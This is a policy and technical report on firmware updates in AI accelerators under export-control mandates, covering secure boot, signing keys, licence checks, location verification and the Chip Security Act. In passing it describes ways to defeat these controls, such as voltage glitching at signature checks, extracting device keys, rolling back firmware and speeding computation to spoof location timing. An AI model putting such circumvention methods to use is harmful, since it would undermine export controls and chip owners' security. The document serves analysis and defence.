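# Upgradable firmware in AI chips under government mandates: adding verification later and guarding against abuse

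## How an AI chip decides which firmware to run

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's control processors, beneath the driver and the operating system. Data centres train and run AI models on chips called accelerators, where firmware starts the hardware, manages memory and settings, and handles the chip's secret keys. The manufacturer can usually replace firmware after sale, and mostly does so for routine reasons, such as fixing faults or supporting new software.

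This maintenance channel has become a policy question because the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips and smugglers evade those controls. One remedy under discussion is the governance-enabled accelerator, a chip with built-in functions that let an outside party verify or restrict how or where the operator uses it. The operator is the company or body that owns or runs the chips after sale. The issuing state is the state that requires these functions by law and can put legal pressure on the manufacturer. If the firmware can change, updates can add checks that a later international agreement calls for. Updates sent through the same channel can also add surveillance, or a means of shutting the chip down from abroad, that nobody mentioned at the time of sale.

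### The layers of code

An accelerator runs several layers of code, and they differ in who can change them.

| Layer | Where it sits | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Read-only memory in the silicon | Nobody |
| Firmware | Flash memory on the board, or files that the driver loads at start-up | Whoever can produce a valid signature from the manufacturer's key |
| Driver | The server that hosts the chip | The operator, using the manufacturer's releases or modified open-source parts |
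| Operating system | The server that hosts the chip | The operator |

"Firmware" here covers many programs. Several components of one accelerator typically have their own firmware, and different companies make some of those components, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for governance-enabled accelerators.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100, gives the best public description of a current design. NVIDIA publishes little about the chip's internals, so the researchers intercepted messages between the driver and the hardware and compared them with patents and talks. Three control processors are relevant here. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks other firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the chip and manages its resources. SEC2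 handles security tasks, including producing evidence of what the chip is running. The researchers could alter the open-source parts of the driver to log its behaviour, but not the firmware, which is closed and which the chip accepts only if NVIDIA has signed it.

### One update, from build to attestation

To create an update, the manufacturer compiles source code into a binary image *m* and computes its hash *H(m)*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image changes. It then signs the hash with its signing key *sk*, the secret key whose signature makes a chip accept a firmware image. This produces a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*), which anyone can check with the matching public key *pk*, though only someone with *sk* can make a valid signature for a different image.

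Firmware signing often uses a small hierarchy of keys. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of security hardware in cars, describes the usual pattern, in which a root key controlled by the manufacturer authorises intermediate keys that sign the images. Manufacturers commonly keep signing keys inside hardware security modules, devices that sign on request without releasing the key.

The image then has to reach the chip. One route in NVIDIA's manuals goes through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that looks after the hardware. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells the operator to send the controller a package that updates all the components of the GPU tray in parallel, including the graphics boot firmware, the switches between GPUs and the external root-of-trust chips. The operator then power-cycles the machine. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*,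 new firmware for the root-of-trust chips becomes active only after someone unplugs every power supply in the system. For the newer rack-scale systems, NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* tells operators to first copy packages marked "prod-signed" to a management node.

The other route, through the driver, is less visible. According to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in NVIDIA's Linux driver manual, the GSP's firmware files come with the driver. An operator who installs a new driver for better performance therefore also installs new firmware, perhaps without thinking of it as a firmware update.

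In all these procedures, the operator installs the firmware, so the issuing state cannot push code into a chip in a foreign data centre by itself. An operator who distrusts a release can decline to install it, but only as long as the old firmware keeps working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that stop operating unless they receive a firmware update regularly, for example every three months.

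When the chip next starts, it performs secure boot, a check that allows firmware to run only if it carries a valid signature from an authorised key. The chip computes the hash of the image it has received, *m′*, and proceeds only if Verify(*pk*, *H(m′)*, *s*) succeeds. The public key may come with the image, but the chip can trust it only if it can compare it with something fixed. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general scheme in which this fixed reference is a public key stored in read-only memory, fuses or write-once memory.

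The H100 checks its firmware in a chain that starts with an external root-of-trust chip, if the board has one, and continues through the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP and SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post cited by Gu and colleagues. The external chip and the FSP's own boot code both check the FSP's firmware. The driver then sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the first GSP image and that image's hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the image, verifies the signature and allows the image to run. That first program then loads, verifies and starts the much larger GSP program.

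Like NVIDIA, Graphcore uses signed boot. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an accelerator whose first bootloader authenticates the second with Graphcore's own firmware signing key.

Once running, a chip can identify itself and its firmware through a signed statement, a process called remote attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines its fused secret with the hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The chip uses the derived key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes in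 the report with NVIDIA's published reference values.

An outsider who relies on those reference values learns which NVIDIA-approved firmware version the chip is running. To learn what that version does, someone independent must read the source code and confirm that it compiles into exactly that image. The statement is also trustworthy only if the chip's private key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their location, since anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

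### What one signing key can authorise

Secure boot checks only whether the holder of the signing key approved the exact bytes of the firmware. *Ontologising Trustworthy in the Telecommunications Domain* (2023) notes that this gives evidence of where the code came from, but not of whether its contents are valid.

Suppose a manufacturer signs four images. The first makes the chip answer timed challenges from servers at known places. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes this as a way to check that exported chips have stayed where they should. The second makes the chip answer the same challenges and also send records of the operator's workloads to a third party. The third slows the chip down. The fourth stops it when a licence lapses, a function that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the possible means of enforcing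 export controls. The formula above returns the same answer for all four. Because the signature check does not distinguish a verification function from an abusive one, it would not prevent a chip that can receive the first image from receiving the others.

The arrangement can also give the state more control over the firmware than the chip's owner has. The check that blocks a thief's firmware also blocks the owner's, so an operator who finds an unwelcome function cannot run a version without it. The issuing state does not need to hold the signing key, because a lawful order to the company that holds it would be enough, with a secrecy clause if the law allows one. Where several companies sign firmware for different components on one board, the state may have more than one company to approach.

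Giving one key so much authority is dangerous even if governments behave well. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes this danger for a related case, the keys that would issue operating licences to chips. A thief who copied them could produce unlimited valid licences, which would defeat the control entirely, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Firmware keys carry similar risks. A thief could write firmware for every chip that trusts the key, and if the key were lost, those chips could no longer be patched. A mandate makes the key a more attractive target, because whoever steals it could also authorise a shutdown.

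### What each party wants from updates

The issuing state wants rules that can change faster than hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what would follow if updates to export regulations could reach chips "through a simple software update". In its example design, a security module blocks any chip without valid, up-to-date firmware, which would force users to install security patches. An issuing state that fears smuggling would value this compulsion, but an operator has most reason to dislike it.

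The manufacturer wants to be able to fix its products, but a reputation for controlling them remotely threatens its sales abroad. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects mandatory disabling functions as permanent flaws that would help hostile actors, but defends diagnostics, monitoring and timely patching "with the user's knowledge and consent". In the company's account, an update is acceptable only if the user consents to it, and a firmware signature does not record that consent.

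Operators want patches, performance and few interruptions. They also want assurance that a routine release contains nothing beyond patches and performance improvements, but at present they mostly have to trust the manufacturer.

The operator's government has wider worries, since a foreign state with influence over the signing key could watch or disable computers that the operator's country depends on for its economy or defense. This fear is strongest for a rival of the issuing state. When Chinese companies buy American chips, China is both the operator's government and the rival. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips. When the buyer is in a third country, its government and the rival government may disagree about which updates to install.

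A rival state might support updates. If it signed an agreement limiting AI development, it would want the other side's chips to support new checks, and a say in what was installed on its own. Petrie and colleagues leave open who makes the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

### Why fixed firmware is a poor way out

A manufacturer could remove the danger of hostile updates by making the firmware unchangeable, but could then never fix the mistakes in it. Recent work by MacDonald and colleagues suggests how many there might be. They ran AI agents over three open-source root-of-trust projects, which contain the code and circuit designs that secure boot depends on. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, 37 of them in runs on the main firmware of one project, Caliptra, which serves data-centre chips.

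The figure counts findings, so one bug that turned up in several runs can count more than once. It also includes missing protections that an attacker could exploit only with some further capability, such as physical access. Still, outsiders can read these projects' code, and security is the projects' whole purpose. In one already known Caliptra bug, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges, which allowed denial of service or arbitrary access to memory. If the firmware could not be changed, a flaw like that would stay for the life of the chip, and any governance function that relied on the firmware would remain exposed. Manufacturers do keep patching, and NVIDIA's firmware guide for its H100 and H200 systems has reached version 26.07.2.

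Keeping updates but constraining them is more promising, and three safeguards recur in proposals and deployed products. Anti-rollback protection stops a chip from loading firmware older than a stored minimum version, so nobody can bring back a signed image with a known flaw. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that must include every released firmware image, so others can detect a secret release. Under k-of-n approval, a chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so it no longer depends on a single key.

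### Changes that no update safeguard sees

All three safeguards act on new firmware images, but a function already present in the chip may need no new image to start working. The H100 has a confidential-computing mode, which encrypts traffic between server and chip and blocks the server's administrators from most of the chip's controls. Gu and colleagues report that this mode can be turned on by a stored setting that takes effect at the next reset. To measure the effect, they read the chip's whole 16-megabyte control space from the server in both modes, about 4.2 million reads each time. Turning the mode on cut the share of fields that returned values from 7.94% to 0.02%, and nearly all the rest returned zero.

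Hardware can also sit idle for years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Driver Unlocks Performance Boosting GPU System Processor* describes the GPU System Processor (GSP) as "in hiding" since the Turing generation of GPUs, until driver version 510.39.01 officially unlocked it. NVIDIA's earlier manual, *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*, had said that a few products already used the processor and that more would in future releases. There was nothing sinister in this, and the activation came with a new driver. But the current manual gives a single configuration parameter that turns the GSP firmware on or off without a new image.

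If a manufacturer shipped a dormant disabling function in an approved image, a later command could activate it without changing the version number, the log or the list of approvals. Reviewers would have had to find the function before approving the image. Attestation helps only if the chip measures the relevant setting.

Errors in boot code or circuit design become permanent when the chip is made and, as MacDonald and colleagues point out, persist in every device sold. Attackers can also target the signature check physically. In the most common such attack, described by Petrie and Aarne, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment when the chip checks the signature. On a chip without protection, the check wrongly passes. OpenTitan, another of the three projects that MacDonald and colleagues examined, defends against this kind of attack by repeating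 important comparisons. It also stores "true" and "false" as the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that one flipped bit cannot change a refusal into an acceptance. An update cannot add such defences to read-only boot code that lacks them.

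## What design studies say an update could add to a chip already sold

The best-developed proposal for adding a governance function by firmware is offline licensing, in which a chip computes only while it holds a licence, a signed, limited permission to operate that can be delivered without an internet connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version he could so that a manufacturer might ship it within a year, both on new chips and as an update to chips already in use.

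### A licence counted in clock cycles

Petrie's firmware meters the chip's clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its circuits. He prefers cycles to a count of arithmetic operations because they closely track running time and every accelerator can already count them. He doesn't need a finer measure because he only wants to switch chips on or off.

A regulator issues each licence as a small file *L* = (*d*, *i*, *n*), where *d* identifies one chip, *i* is a licence number and *n* is the number of cycles allowed. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a chip running at 1.5 GHz a little under eight days. The regulator signs the file with its own key, which is separate from the manufacturer's signing key. After secure boot, the firmware does the following:

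1. It looks in local memory for a licence. It accepts one only if *d* matches the chip, *i* is higher than the number of any licence used before, *n* is a sensible value, and the signature verifies against the regulator's public key.
2. It stores *i* as the new highest number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds *n* to the chip's allowance.
3. It reduces the allowance as the chip runs.
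4. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts the chip and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and refuses all computation until one arrives.

An operator with disconnected chips could email the chips' identities to the regulator and copy the returned licences onto them by hand. Petrie would let manufacturers distribute the licence files but not decide who gets a licence, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The regulator could stop a chip without sending it anything, by issuing no more licences and waiting for the chip's allowance to run out.

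An expired license could also slow a chip instead of shutting it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, it would be too slow to train large models.

The regulator's public key sits inside the firmware image. The manufacturer's signature stops an operator from replacing that key, but the manufacturer could replace it in the next release. The issuing state could therefore use the manufacturer to change who licenses the chips, even if a neutral body held that role at first. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. That rule would also be in the firmware, so the manufacturer could remove it in a later release.

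### What the design needs from existing silicon

The design needs secure boot, anti-rollback protection and some permanent memory that the operator cannot rewrite. Without anti-rollback protection, operators could return to firmware that lacks the licence check. Petrie thinks the H100 probably has all three. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the external chip that checks the GPU's firmware also blocks rollback, which implies some protected memory. Petrie could not establish how much of that memory is free.

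Ordinary flash memory is a poor place to store the highest licence number, because an operator could copy its contents, use a licence and then write the old contents back. Fuses avoid this because nobody can reset a blown one, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With 100 spare bits and one bit per licence, a chip that lasts five years could receive a new licence every 18 days on average. In the basic design, every restart would also use up another licence and another bit, because any unused allowance disappears when the power goes off. The regulator could save bits by issuing larger licences, but it would then take longer to stop a chip.

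Petrie also describes an alternative that needs no record of past licences. At each start, the chip produces a request containing random data, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. This would stop the operator from reusing licences, but every restart would need a reply from the regulator, which would also learn when each machine restarted.

The meter and the halting routine can be physically attacked. Someone might tamper with the wires that carry the cycle count, or find a way to run computations that avoids the check. Petrie would compare several readings and discard the remaining allowance if they disagreed, though a faulty sensor could also trigger this penalty. He accepts that physical attacks might succeed, but relies on them being expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, judging firmware licences on current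 chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though they think security cameras around the machines might help.

To get the update installed, Petrie proposes a legal order where possible. Otherwise, the government could make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Such incentives work on companies that want to stay on good terms with the manufacturer and the regulator. Someone holding smuggled chips has little reason to install the update, so firmware licensing would do more to prevent future diversion than to recover chips that have already disappeared.

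Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but he calls these figures rough because the chips' internal designs are not public. He expects the work to be easier than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because licensing firmware does not have to distinguish between workloads. That difference counts against his further claim that a move to finer usage controls "could be done with an additional firmware update". The licence format and the approval process could carry over, but a rule such as "inference only", which would let a chip run finished models but not train new ones, requires the firmware to distinguish between workloads, a task he left out to keep the design simple.

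### From firmware licences to tamper-proof chips

CNAS's staged plan starts with the same kind of firmware licence, as an extra precaution on exports that the government already intends to allow to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware would follow, so that inspectors could see whether anyone had interfered with a chip. Later generations would be designed to resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that the hardware work would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of four more years before enough of the resulting chips are in use. Petrie would keep the same licence format throughout, so that the regulator could keep its procedures when the hardware changed.

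CNAS also points out that once a government has mandated the security features, they "need not be used immediately". This would suit a state preparing for a treaty whose terms nobody knows yet, but a foreign buyer would see the dormant functions as a danger.

### How much further firmware could go

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends guarding AI chips as states guard enriched uranium, proposes a wider set of firmware functions. Chips such as the H100 would determine their own location, shut down outside permitted territory and request periodic authorisation to run. They would also connect only to listed chips and block either training or inference unless authorised. The paper presents these functions as a way to support export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work, but it does not work out protocols for them.

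The location check is the closest to being ready. If a chip answers a server's challenge after time *t*, it can be no further away than *vt*/2, where *v* is the speed of light. Using several servers can narrow the position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart think that this method may not require new hardware, whereas location by GPS or mobile-phone masts would require an antenna that the chips lack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that location reports could also make compliance easier for owners by letting them show that they have not passed their chips to restricted buyers.

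For functions that have to inspect the workload, Petrie and Aarne compare firmware with new hardware and with software on the host server. Server software can produce evidence about the programs run there, but an operator can avoid it by running different software. Firmware can stop the chip from working at all. New hardware would be more secure, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add to the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that.

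An update could give new tasks to several processors on existing boards. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control cores, some of which make up the GSP, which can access everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. The network card that links a server to the rest of the cluster also has programmable cores and can read the accelerator's memory directly. The memory stacks beside the chip hold the workload but currently have little or no programmable logic.

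An update to the GSP would therefore have access to a very wide range of the operator's work, whatever the update was for. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne require that the design contain no backdoors for surveillance or control, and they want third parties to be able to check this. Updating the GSP is the quickest way to add a governance function to chips already sold, but it is also one of the hardest to audit. Petrie and Aarne concede that auditors may find it harder to rule out backdoors in firmware on a proprietary chip than in a small, open-source processor dedicated to the task.

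Even complete access to one chip may reveal little about a large project. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The training and inference modes in *Superintelligence Strategy* would therefore probably need data from many chips or a classifier that infers the workload from outward signs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. It found no systematic test against operators who disguise their workloads.

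### Five functions and how a state could misuse them

Firmware can put a chip's existing components to new use but cannot add missing ones, so the third column of this table shows the limit of what an update can add.

| Function | What firmware can do | Hardware it presupposes | Possible surveillance or disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Sign a server's timed challenge | A device key that nobody can extract; quick, predictable replies; a network connection. The servers keep the time, so the chip needs no secure clock | A continuous record of where a company keeps its chips; a shutdown when a country falls out of favour |
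| Licence check | Verify licences, count cycles, halt or slow the chip | Protected memory for used licences; a fixed device identity; a reliable meter, or a secure clock if licences expire by date | Withholding licences from chosen customers; learning when machines restart |
| Usage log | Record operations, or hashes of memory contents | Access to the workload; protected memory; a device key to sign the record | Revealing what a company trains and how; searching old records for new purposes |
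| Multi-chip compute count | Attach to all outgoing data a tally of the operations behind it, listed by source to avoid double counting. Petrie and Aarne estimate 30 MB for a million sources | A trusted component on the path of all data between chips; a reliable operation counter; authenticated links; for outside data, proof of its origin or an enforced delay | Showing which chips work together and how large each project is; halting a project as it nears a limit |
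| Encrypted links between chips | Exchange keys and decide which chips may communicate | Fast encryption circuits; device keys; a secure source of random numbers | Mapping a company's clusters; splitting a cluster by refusing to approve a connection |

In the simplest version of the usage log, which Petrie and Aarne take from earlier work, the chip takes snapshots of its memory at random moments and stores only their hashes. At an audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots together with the code and data. The auditor checks that the snapshots match the hashes and that the code accounts for the changes from one snapshot to the next. A single chip could also store a full list of its operations, at about 10 kB per second, or just under 1 GB a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB every second, so no single chip could store the whole cluster's record.

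The logs could stay with the operator until an incident, or go to a regulator after a delay. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that regulators could update their classifier and run it over old logs to find breaches the earlier version missed. Under a treaty, this might deter cheating, because a later classifier could detect a disguise that works today. Without a treaty, it would let an issuing state search months of a foreign company's work for things the company never agreed to disclose.

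The hardware limit is clearest for encrypted links, because the computing power they need can be calculated. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Encrypting a stream of *B* bytes per second would therefore use 75*B*/(1.98 × 10¹⁵) of the chip's capacity. That is about 3% for the fast links between GPUs (900 GB per second), 11% for all traffic to and from the chip's memory, and 0.5% for the slower connection to the server and the wider network.

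These estimates are rough and leave out added delay. The H100's confidential-computing mode already encrypts the slower connection, with some loss of speed. A manufacturer might be able to make the chip's main processing units encrypt the rest, but it would need a safe way to deliver the keys to them. Dedicated circuits would avoid most of the overhead, but an update can't add them.

IFP's policy proposal *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* reaches much the same conclusion about what requires new hardware. It says cryptographic proofs could in theory verify some claims about AI workloads without new hardware, but require far too much computation at present. It also warns that many cheap forms of tampering would defeat monitoring that does not rely on secure hardware. It therefore calls for a separate verification processor in a tamper-proof enclosure on future chips.

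### Moving the control into the silicon

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie no longer tries to cover chips already sold. His earlier firmware design depended on one signature check and one halting routine, and an attacker who defeated either could run the chip freely. The new design spreads thousands of independent security blocks across the chip, each controlling a small piece of essential logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Each block starts with no allowance when the power comes on, generates a 128-bit random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number.

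An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100.

The drawback is that a manufacturer cannot add blocks to a finished chip, repair a faulty block or give it a new rule. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw could prevent legitimate use. He mentions possible later versions that would license particular workloads or keep an audit log, but a manufacturer would have to build those functions in before sale.

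The public keys for checking licences are also built into the circuit, so nobody could quietly add a new licensor through a firmware update. This protects the operator, but it also means a later treaty could not transfer control to an international body unless the designers had included that body's key from the start or the original holder handed over its own.

Operators would still have reason to worry about surveillance. To obtain licences, each chip has to send out about 10 kB of random numbers, and Petrie admits that this may raise fears of leaked data, especially in data centres cut off from the internet. Well-encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an operator could not tell from the output whether the chip was leaking secrets. To check, someone would have to inspect the circuit design and then take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that they matched it.

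### What engineers have built so far

All these designs rest on public documentation and estimates. They suggest that an update could add a licence check to a chip with the H100's security features if enough protected memory is free. None of the studies reports such firmware running on a production accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates location checks in software as achievable with engineering effort alone, but on-chip compute metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research. Those ratings come from a literature review, so an independent build would still be needed to confirm them. The one working prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention for their wider scheme measures an accelerator's power use from outside.

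Several projects from 2026 avoid the accelerator's firmware. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify a GPU by its manufacturing variations instead of a secret key, which could be extracted. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Each challenge includes a new number that changes the pattern, so old answers can't be reused.

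In 480 runs on 24 rented H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When Tee and Happel took the better match from two runs, it was right every time. The method grew out of research into privacy risks in web browsers, so the same kind of fingerprint can track a device without its owner's consent.

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is long for a distance measurement. An operator who found a way to do the computation just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel about 4,300 km further each way. Tee and Happel recognise this danger but have not yet tested it. They also do not know whether fingerprints stay stable through restarts, transport and temperature changes. Their scheme records each chip's fingerprint before sale, so for chips already in use, someone would have to record it on site.

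*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) likewise uses timing differences to identify a GPU and its network location without a manufacturer's key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes working outside the chip, collecting evidence of computation from the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *WADJET* (2026) comes closer to licensing because it experiments with authorising whole computing jobs, but it uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Outside researchers can load their own designs onto FPGAs, but only NVIDIA can sign firmware for an H100, so an independent team could not properly test Petrie's licence check on that chip without the company's help.

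## What the chip bills, Nvidia and China have said about functions added later

The United States is close to adopting a mandate that some of these designs could build on, though none of them has the force of law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored it in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. One cosponsor, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wants the law to go further.

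As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources described the changes to the Act as minimal, but the negotiators had not yet released the text. An amendment to the defence bill that Huizenga offered in June is the closest guide to the Act's wording.

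### From "shall" to "may"

The first version, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* of May 2025, was the most open-ended. It gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Commerce then had a year to study what else to add, for purposes including "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary of Commerce thought appropriate. It had to examine workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips acquired illicitly. If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it had to require them within two more years.

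Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the bill's whole text, extended the first deadline to a year. It listed audits and company certifications among the acceptable mechanisms and added a clause on kill switches and geofencing (preventing a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also appears to drop workload verification and modified functionality from the study.

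The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration. Under the main provisions, as quoted in the blogger Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Commerce would have to require reliable verification of whether a chip had been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms later, whereas the 2025 bill used "shall".

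Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the June text, added a first step in which Commerce would report to Congress on the available mechanisms. Commerce's rule would have to be consistent with the report's recommendations.

| Text | First requirement | Further mechanisms | Kill switches and geofencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Location verification within 180 days | Study within one year, covering workload verification and changes to the functions of illicitly acquired chips; Commerce must adopt what it finds appropriate | No clause |
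| July 2025 draft | Location verification within one year | Study of "enhancements"; Commerce must adopt what it finds appropriate | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |
| June 2026 amendment | Verification within one year of whether a chip has been illegally diverted | Study within two years, repeated annually for three more; Commerce may require enhancements or additional mechanisms | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require them |

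The bills are moving towards a narrower mandate with more discretion for Commerce. The June amendment no longer lists workload verification or modified functionality, but the study must still cover "any other method" that the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation. A workload check could fit that description, so the Secretary could still include one in the study but would not have to.

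The first requirement might not involve firmware. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee text, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. If Commerce does choose electronic location checks, the June amendment favors doing them in code, because under one clause nothing in the section directs Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. This makes compliance easier for existing chip designs and makes the update channel more important.

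### When a new requirement reaches a chip already abroad

In both the 2025 bill and the June amendment, Commerce's requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Suppose a Malaysian company buys chips with a location check in 2028, and in 2030 Commerce also requires a usage log. The new rule does not oblige the company to add the log if it keeps the chips where they are, but the rule does apply if it sells them to another Malaysian company.

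In practice the difference could be smaller. A manufacturer that had to put the log into new chips might prefer to maintain one firmware release for the whole model, and the Malaysian company would then receive the log with its security patches. The June amendment neither requires nor prevents this.

If Congress enacted the June text in December 2026, Commerce could still be adding mechanisms under the Act in late 2033. The report would be due by July 2027 and the first requirement by December 2027. The studies of enhancements would be due each December from 2028 to 2031, and Commerce may act on each study for two years after completing it. The functions required of a chip bought in 2028 could therefore change for most of its useful life, at least if the buyer ever wanted to resell it.

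The limits on this power are mostly procedural. Commerce must consult the public, study costs and possible new vulnerabilities, and prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. It must also explain how its rules can work in countries with their own data-privacy or data-localisation laws. A foreign operator could submit comments but would have no vote. Neither the 2025 bill nor the June amendment mentions signing keys or requires manufacturers to publish firmware or tell operators what an update contains.

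No one seems to have budgeted for checking firmware, either. CBO expects the committee's version to require the equivalent of ten extra full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. It assigns them to finalising regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and writing reports, but not to reviewing firmware.

An operator that removed an unwelcome function might also attract attention. The June amendment allows the final rule to require reports of evidence of tampering, which includes efforts to disable or circumvent a security mechanism. The committee text that Rehman quoted made such reporting compulsory.

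The same powers could help a later international agreement. The Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip sent abroad. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, wants Congress to make the record compulsory because it could be useful for verifying a treaty. That is plausible for exported chips, but the June amendment exempts chips in the United States, so the Act would not provide the evidence about American data centres that China or any other treaty partner would also need.

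Rehman also objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. A treaty that adopted only the Act's scheduled audits would have the same weakness. A timed challenge from a server could come at any moment, so treaty negotiators might find the electronic option more useful, even though operators have more reason to fear it.

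### What the kill-switch clause limits

Under the clause in Huizenga's June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" take any of the listed actions. The first is requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, or that may "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully" was not in the July 2025 draft.

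Supporters of the Act describe this clause as a prohibition. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, answers the charge that the Act requires "a security backdoor, kill switch, or spyware" by claiming that it "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the clause only prevents anyone from reading the section as an order to Commerce to require a kill switch. It doesn't stop Commerce from requiring one, or manufacturers from building one.

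Lawyers could disagree about whether Commerce might still require a kill switch as an enhancement. A manufacturer challenging such a rule would argue that Congress plainly did not want one. That argument seems good, but it would apply only to this Act. Another item in the same list preserves every other enforcement power that Commerce and other departments have under export-control law "or any other provision of law". Those powers are already wide. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, notes that Commerce can block or allow exports of advanced chips without involving Congress. Commerce could use that power to press a manufacturer for a function that the Act does not require.

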